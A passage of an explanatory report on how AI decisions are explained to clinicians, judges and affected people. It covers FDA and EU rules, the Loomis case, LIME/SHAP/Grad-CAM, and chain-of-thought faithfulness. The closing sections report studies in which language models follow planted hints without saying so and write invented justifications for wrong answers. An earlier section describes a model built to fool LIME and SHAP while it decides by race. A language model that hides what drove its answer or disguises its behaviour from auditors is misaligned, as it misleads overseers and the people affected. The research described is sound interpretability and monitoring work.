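### What FDA wants clinicians to know

To meet the criterion on independent review, FDA (2026) recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians:

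- the purpose of the software, the professionals it is for and the patients it covers;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method (an expert panel, say, or machine learning), the data and the results of validation studies;
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything known or unknown that affects the recommendation, such as a missing or corrupted value.

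These items would expose several of the errors in the apixaban example, such as an out-of-date weight or a missing medication list. FDA also recommends that developers identify their sources, for instance by giving the date or version of a guideline, and show how the software applied its logic to the patient. It advises putting the most important information first to avoid overloading clinicians. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. However, they are not binding, and a developer can choose another method that makes independent review possible.

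The FDA gives examples of software that passes and software that fails. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes. It names the guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's data match their criteria, and shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and its labelling states its purpose, users and patients. Clinicians can't see which information it took from the record or which variables most influenced its recommendation. They also don't get enough detail about the data to judge whether the results apply to their patients. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, discloses its inputs but fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify which studies best match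 the patient.

This is a lower standard than verifiability in Fok and Weld's sense. A clinician with the full reports of a dozen trials can review the basis for a recommendation, but reading them may take longer than choosing a drug without the software. A list of influential variables would fill one of the gaps in the mammogram program, but wouldn't necessarily show whether its recommendation was right.

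### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced the September 2022 version of the guidance on January 6, 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes, and issued a small correction on January 29.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was generally a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says the new version more explicitly permits single recommendations. FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the criterion on supporting professional judgement. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. A program that applied the apixaban label would probably benefit, because the label usually gives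 one dose for each patient.

According to an analysis in the National Law Review, FDA has also removed most of the language that automatically classed software for time-critical decisions as directing the clinician. It now treats urgency mainly as an obstacle to independent review, since a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation. The result is often the same, and an alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device. FDA is lenient towards a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from a few routine facts, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

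FDA's discussion of *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, has moved to the same place. FDA counts both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt as automation bias. In deciding whether clinicians can independently review a recommendation, it now considers how automated the software is as well as how urgent the decision is.

McCarty (2026) writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback". Software developers complained that FDA had added restrictions that aren't in the statute, which doesn't mention urgency or the number of options. The revision partly addresses their complaints.

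One can also argue that the new guidance is too loose. A single recommendation gives the clinician nothing to compare it with. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, people accepted more wrong answers when they saw a single recommendation than when they saw only the evidence for every option. The developer is also the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. A program that did not account for a patient's itraconazole would wrongly present one of the usual doses of apixaban as the only option.

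### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Most fall on *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own name. Others fall on *deployers*, the organizations that use the system, such as hospitals and courts.

Medical systems usually become high-risk through Annex I of the Act, a list of EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and needs an independent assessment before sale. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, lists medical devices among the products covered. EU law requires an independent assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most diagnostic AI is high-risk.

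Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. This would cover a program that drafts rulings, but purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, doesn't count. Annex III also includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

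A simple program that calculates a dose from written rules may fall outside the Act, because the preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. But some rule-based programs do count as AI, since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists expert systems among the kinds of AI that independent bodies can apply to assess.

### Instructions, oversight and explanations under the Act

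*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and any known risks. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system works for particular groups and what input data it needs. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a system that gives no reasons for individual recommendations doesn't clearly break this rule.

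Under *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this oversight is meant above all to deal with risks that persist after providers have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

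Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, because a doctor can know that people over-rely on software and still follow a wrong recommendation. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty of awareness. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the hospital, not the provider, controls how many cases its doctors must review in an hour.

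*Article 86* gives the person affected by a decision, not the reviewer, the right to an explanation from the deployer. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies even if a human made the final choice, provided they based it on the system's output. But it covers only Annex III systems, so a patient can't use it to ask about a diagnostic program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

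Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Courts and other Annex III uses | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: information for deployers | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Article 14: human oversight | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
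| Article 86: explanation for the person affected | 2 August 2026 (unchanged) | Does not apply, unless Annex III also lists the use |

Article 86 formally applies already, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before then. If a system is on the market before those rules start, the Act generally covers it only after its design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities, which would include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For medical devices, the Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those limits, so the duties for diagnostic software could still change before they start.

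### Why a formula is not an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of certain fully automated decisions about them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy enough. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score, which indicated that CK's credit was very good.

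A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify this information.

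The CJEU set a different standard, under which the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The agency must give an explanation even if its system is complex. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The apixaban explanation did this by giving the dose for a heavier patient.

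The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, but CK had reason to doubt the agency's explanation only because a very good score was inconsistent with the refusal.

If a company objects that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

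Because the right concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", it doesn't normally apply when a doctor or judge makes the decision. The boundary is less clear when people defer to a score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that a hospital's doctors almost always follow might fall under the GDPR. Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive.

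### Sentencing with a secret score

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

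The judge had received a report with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates risk from a defendant's criminal record and an interview. Its bar charts showed Loomis as high-risk on all three scales: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge cited the assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation. The maker of COMPAS, then called Northpointe, kept secret how the tool weighted the factors and calculated the scores.

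Loomis argued that this secrecy made it impossible to challenge the scores' accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the interview answers and public records that went into the report. That check would reveal a wrong fact, but not a wrong weight or a miscalculation. The Public Safety Assessment's points are public, so the defence can redo the whole calculation.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, noting that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry five warnings:

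- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
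- Its developers designed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

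The court expected the warnings to change as new evidence appeared. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, which left the ruling in place. Idaho, by contrast, passed a law in 2019 that opens the data and documents behind pretrial scoring tools to public inspection and lets defendants see all the calculations behind their own score. Developers can't use trade secrecy to withhold this information in a criminal case.

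### General facts and reasons for one case

| Rule | Who gets the information | About the system in general | About the single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criterion on independent review | Clinician | Purpose, method, data and validation | The patient's facts, how the logic applied to them, and what is missing |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospital or court | Purpose, accuracy, limits and risks | Help with interpreting the output, where applicable |
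| AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewer | Abilities, limits and automation bias | The means to interpret and override the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role in the decision | The main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Person affected | The procedure and principles applied | Which data counted and, in some cases, what would have changed the result |
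| *State v. Loomis* | Sentencing judge | Five warnings | No reasons for the score |

Of these rules, only the FDA criterion comes with detailed recommendations for what a reviewer should learn about a single case. The *Loomis* warnings are the same for every defendant, so they may make a judge more sceptical of COMPAS in general but can't help the judge tell which defendants' scores are wrong. Explanations under Article 86 and the GDPR do concern a single case, and they go to the person affected, who knows their own circumstances and has a strong motive to check. But that person normally receives the explanation after the decision, so they can use it to challenge a mistake but not to prevent one.

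None of the rules explicitly requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. FDA comes closest, noting that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. But it sets no pass mark, and a test could show that clinicians understood an explanation without showing that they rejected wrong advice. The accuracy figures in Article 13 describe only the system. A regulator could interpret "effectively overseen" in Article 14 as requiring an experiment with reviewers, but the article doesn't mention one, or any measure such as the resistance rate. A manufacturer could therefore show that its system is right in 95% of cases, and fully disclose its data and inputs, without testing how often clinicians follow the system when it is wrong.

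## Do feature scores and heat maps help a reviewer check a prediction?

One of FDA's objections to the mammogram program was that clinicians couldn't see which variables had most influenced its recommendation. Developers can produce this information for almost any learned model with a post-hoc method, which runs after the model has made its prediction. The result is usually a score for each input or a heat map whose colours mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

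### How the methods work

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a complex model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance with a different age or blood pressure, and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it chooses the linear model g that minimizes

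Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, and the sum runs over the altered copies x′. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies that resemble the original case, and the penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of inputs that g uses. The coefficients of g are the feature scores.

*SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also runs the model on altered copies, but it divides the credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings according to what each member contributes. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

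*Grad-CAM* makes heat maps for image classifiers. These classifiers process a picture in layers, and one of the last layers records roughly where each of many visual patterns occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. It then combines the patterns' locations, giving more weight to patterns that would raise the score more, and lays the result over the picture.

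A *counterfactual* is the smallest change to the input that would change the output. The apixaban explanation contained one, because it gave the dose for a patient who weighed more than 60 kg. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a related idea, the contrastive explanation, in a stricter sense than Miller's. It is a set of inputs where changing them can change the output while all other inputs stay fixed, and every input in the set is needed. A single case can have several contrastive explanations.

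### Sharing out a pneumonia risk

Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from two findings, fever and an opacity (a pale patch on a chest X-ray).

| Findings | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% |
| Opacity only | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

A patient with both fever and the opacity has an estimated risk of 70%, compared with 10% for a patient with neither. How much of that 60-point rise comes from the fever depends on which finding is added first. Adding fever first raises the risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. Adding it after the opacity raises the risk by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. The Shapley value for fever is the average of these two increases, 20 points. The opacity adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 40. The two values add up to the full 60-point rise.

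For any number of inputs n, the score of input i is

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when input i is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of sets.

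This calculation doesn't depend on whether the patient has pneumonia. Two patients might both have a fever and an opacity, one from pneumonia and the other from a urinary infection and a lung tumour. The model gives both a risk of 70%, with 20 points for fever and 40 for the opacity. The scores correctly describe what raised the model's estimate, but a doctor can't use them to tell the two patients apart. They would reveal a wrong input, such as a fever the patient doesn't have, but a plain list of the inputs would reveal it too.

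A counterfactual is slightly more useful for checking inputs. If the hospital issues a warning for any risk above 50%, removing either the fever (leaving a 40% risk) or the opacity (leaving a 20% risk) would remove the warning. The doctor learns that a faulty thermometer could have caused the warning, and can take the temperature again. But the two patients would still get the same counterfactuals.

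### Heat maps of scrambled models

The best-known technical tests of feature scores and heat maps date from 2018 to 2023, and later work has fixed some of the faults they found. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heat map shows what a trained model responded to, erasing what the model has learned should change the map. They replaced the learned settings of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the originals.

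Randomizing the model's settings changed Grad-CAM's maps and maps of the plain gradient, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every setting was random. Guided Backpropagation's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. An outline of the lungs would look sensible to a doctor even if the model had learned nothing about lungs.

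In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The classifiers memorized over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, which an observer could easily take for a sensible explanation.

Whether Guided Backpropagation passes the test depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments in which it passed on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Newer classifiers can also be designed so that their maps pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents one whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomized its settings. Passing shows that a map depends on what the model has learned, which is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't guarantee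 one.

### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues built models designed to make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. They used data on 6,172 Florida defendants whom Northpointe's COMPAS tool had scored, but they did not test COMPAS itself. They started with a model that predicted "high risk" for every African-American defendant and "low risk" for everyone else. An auditor who ran LIME on this model would see at once that it used only race.

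LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of the input, many of which don't resemble any real defendant. The researchers then exploited this by training a second classifier to recognize the copies. The combined system decided by race when the input looked like a real defendant, and by a made-up feature unrelated to race when it looked like an altered copy.

With the disguise in place, LIME ranked the made-up feature as most important for every defendant in the test set, although the system still judged all of them by race. With SHAP, the disguise moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants, and the system gave the same answer as the racist model for 91%. The disguise fails if the second classifier can't reliably recognize altered copies. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but a judge who sees a list of innocent-looking factors still can't tell whether someone built the model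 to produce it. Scores for models without a disguise might also be misleading, since a model's output for impossible defendants may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often encountered this. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and towards approval under another.

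Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods were almost uncorrelated (0.001). When the researchers asked people who work with such methods how they resolve disagreements, 86% of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or "don't know".

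Often no single method is the right one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every such method rests on assumptions, for example about what to compare the case with. In the pneumonia example, the scores of 20 and 40 came from a comparison with a patient who had neither finding. Suppose the software instead compares the patient with the average visitor to a fever clinic, where 90% of people have a fever and 20%, independently, have an opacity. The average risk there is 28.6%, and the same calculation gives about 2 points to fever and 39 to the opacity. The model, the patient and the 70% risk are unchanged, and neither set of scores is wrong.

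Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these assumptions and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. Such reporting would help a specialist, but it would give a doctor on a ward one more thing to interpret. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more often. That would be less confusing, but the methods can agree and still leave out what the doctor needs to know.

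### A score of zero for the input that matters

Shapley values can mislead even when the software calculates them exactly. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of a model with two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is "yes", the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is "no", the output is 1.5 when B is "yes" and −0.5 when B is "no". When both are "yes", the output is 1, and only a change in A could alter it. Yet A gets a Shapley value of 0 and B gets 0.25.

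The reason is that learning A raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the average change is zero. The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Learning A first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) checked how often Shapley values, a type of feature score, rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. They tested all 65,536 possible functions of four yes-or-no inputs, and called an input irrelevant if it belonged to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. For 61.7% of the functions, the misranking occurred in at least one case. The problem is less common than that figure suggests, because each function has 16 cases and at most about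 10% of all cases were affected. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem isn't limited to functions of four inputs.

Huang and Marques-Silva also checked the SHAP software against exact Shapley values in 3,200 cases from six small public datasets. The two ranked the inputs in the same order in only 3.5% of cases.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the misleading exact scores to a single choice, defining v(S) as the model's average output. It proposes setting v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In the example above, A then gets 1 and B gets 0, as one would hope. Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking, the average similarity ranged from 0.84 on one dataset to zero on another, so how much the new definition changes the ranking depends heavily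 on the data and model.

SHAP scores measure how each input moves the output away from the average, and zero is the correct score by that measure. But a doctor who takes a score of zero to mean "doesn't matter" would skip the one fact that could change the recommendation.

### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

For medical images, researchers can compare a heat map with the place where an expert sees the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods of producing heat maps on models that detect 10 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists marked where each finding was, and a separate group of three did the same to show how well people agree. A heat map scored a hit if its brightest point lay inside the marked area.

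Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than that of the second group of radiologists. It did worst on lung lesions, with a gap of 65.9%, and it did worse on findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred in several places. The map could be wrong even when the model was accurate. When given one X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and one without, the model scored the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. But the brightest point of the map was on the device in only 36% of the X-rays.

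Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that such a miss has two possible causes. The model may have used some other part of the image, in which case the map accurately explains a suspicious prediction. Or the model may have used the right part and the map is wrong. A radiologist can't tell from the map which has happened. A bright spot on the diseased area also doesn't prove that the model relied on that area.

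Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *MedicalPatchNet* by changing the model. Their program cuts a chest X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately, and averages the scores to get the result. The map displays these 64 scores, so it accurately shows how much each square contributed. The program was as accurate as a standard classifier. Its hit rate was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the standard classifier, but the brightest point was still outside the radiologists' markings more than half of the time. The map also doesn't show why a square got a high score, because a neural network still calculates each score.

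Other recent results vary widely. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, published in February 2026, reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' markings, where 1 is a perfect match. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics*, from December 2025, reports an overlap of only 0.08, yet concludes from a few example maps that the model relies on clinically relevant features. So a hospital can't assume that Grad-CAM will work for a new model just because it worked for another, and a few pictures selected by the manufacturer are poor evidence that it does.

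### Testing instead of explaining

If explanations of single predictions are this unreliable, perhaps hospitals should test systems thoroughly instead of asking for explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this priority in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors use such drugs because experience and trials show that they help. London thought medicine should judge AI in the same way, by its measured accuracy and reliability for its intended use.

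Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in their 2021 paper *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They pointed out that even an accurate heat map shows only which part of an image influenced the prediction, not which feature in that part did. A bright patch on a chest X-ray might mean that the model responded to an opacity, the outline of the heart, or a texture that no doctor would notice. They recommended rigorous validation instead, including tests on data from other hospitals.

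Much of this is now standard advice. In their October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues call for tests on independent data and on new patients, separate results for subgroups, studies of how clinicians use the system, and monitoring once it is in use.

The main objection is that a reviewer can't tell from an average whether this case is one of the errors. If a system is right for 950 of 1,000 test patients, the doctor has the same test report for those 950 as for the other 50. Results for subgroups help somewhat. They might show that the system is right for 873 of the 900 patients under 80 (97%) but only 77 of the 100 older ones (77%). A doctor with an 85-year-old patient then knows to be careful, but still has to work out whether the system is wrong about this patient.

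This is a good argument against relying on validation alone, but it doesn't show that feature scores would fill the gap. The 23 patients' scores might look just like everyone else's. Outside medicine, Yao (2026) tested the effect of feature scores directly in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, which asked people whether short news items were true. When the system was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it about 61% of the time, whether they saw SHAP scores for the words or only the recommendation. The study included few wrong recommendations, so it could have missed a modest benefit. To find the 23 errors, a doctor would need information about the patient to compare with the recommendation, such as the dated weight in the apixaban example.

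The case for validation is also weaker in court, where the right answers needed for a test are often never known.

### Finding the wrong cue

Validation can also miss a fault that heat maps reveal. Many chest X-rays show a small metal "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side. Markers can differ between hospitals, and so can the share of patients who are ill, so a marker may help predict the diagnosis even though it has no medical meaning. Wienholt and colleagues cite Zech and colleagues, whose network sometimes relied on these markers to detect pneumonia, and DeGrave and colleagues, who found similar shortcuts in models for COVID-19.

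If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the shortcut works on them too, so the measured accuracy is high. A test at a new hospital might show that accuracy falls, but not why. As with the mole classifier and its rulers, a developer may find the likely cause by looking through many heat maps. The developer can then check it by covering the marker and running the model again. If the output changes, the model was using the marker, and the developer can remove markers from the training images and retrain the model.

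For this purpose the explanations don't need to be right every time, because the developer looks for a pattern across many cases and can confirm it by experiment. Feature scores can also reveal such patterns in models that use tabular data, for instance by showing that a model of reoffending relies heavily on postcodes. But the absence of suspicious patterns in the maps or scores doesn't prove that a model is sound, as the disguised racist model showed.

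## Does a language model's written reasoning show why it gave its answer?

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are separate methods that someone runs on a finished prediction, but a language model can write its own explanation. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether that explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

### Where the text comes from

A language model writes its reasoning as it writes any other text, one word at a time, and each word depends on all the text before it, including the question and the model's own earlier words. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues showed models do much better on complex problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Developers now train *reasoning models* to do this by default, often at great length.

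Writing the steps helps because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word. To give the defendant arrested for shoplifting a score for missing court without writing any steps, a model would have to find the points for the conviction and the missed dates, add them and convert the total to a score all at once. If it first writes "1 + 4 = 5 points", it can use that total in the next step.

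A language model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. The answer depends directly on the question as well as on the written steps, so a detail in the question can change the answer without appearing in the steps. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and the reward is the same whether or not the steps mention everything that mattered. Some of the steps may also have no effect on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

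Many users never see the model's reasoning steps. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that products may hide the reasoning, show a summary by a smaller model, or display only a label such as "analysing". A clinician might therefore be reading the full reasoning, a summary of it, or just the explanation in the final answer, and these can differ a great deal.

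### Planting a hint

Researchers can't simply look inside a model to see what decided its answer, but they can plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it. This *hint test* has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to C, check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

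Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to the question that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that hints could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

The AI company Anthropic repeated the test on two early reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. They learned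 to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer, for example that fish increases the risk of cancer.

Both models are now long out of date, and newer results are mixed. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026) covers eleven models and several types of hint. For every combination of model and hint type, the model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. The models usually wrote out how they used a hint even when they could have used it without writing anything.

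How often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint's influence also depends on where the hint came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download. They gave each model information about a person's preferences, such as liberal or conservative views, and then asked about something like a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The information was either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had supposedly retrieved. For every model, the reasoning mentioned tailoring the answer less often when the preference came from the retrieved document, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also mentioned tailoring less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history.

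Systems in hospitals and courts often retrieve documents in this way. A program that drafts rulings might find a judge's old emails along with the case file, adapt the draft to the views in them, and leave no sign of this in its reasoning.

### Hidden reasoning and the displayed answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning of 12 open-weight models with the answers they displayed. The questions came from general-knowledge and science tests, and each included a misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched both the reasoning and the displayed answer for words related to the hint.

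| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and displayed answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Displayed answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 19.6% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these displayed answers were just a letter, which is uninformative but not misleading. Others contained an invented justification. In one question about diabetes and urinary catheters, the hint pointed to the wrong option, that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral crusts on a catheter. DeepSeek R1's reasoning contained an argument for a different option, that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow. But its displayed answer contained an argument that was not in the reasoning, that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so leaves fewer minerals to form crusts. A doctor who saw only the displayed answer would have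 found a plausible mechanism and no mention of the hint.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Searching for words such as "professor" or "source" misses paraphrases. The reasoning is also more likely than the answer to contain such a word by chance, because it is usually much longer. Young also cites a companion study in which changing only the detection method changed the measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

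### Removing the stated reasons

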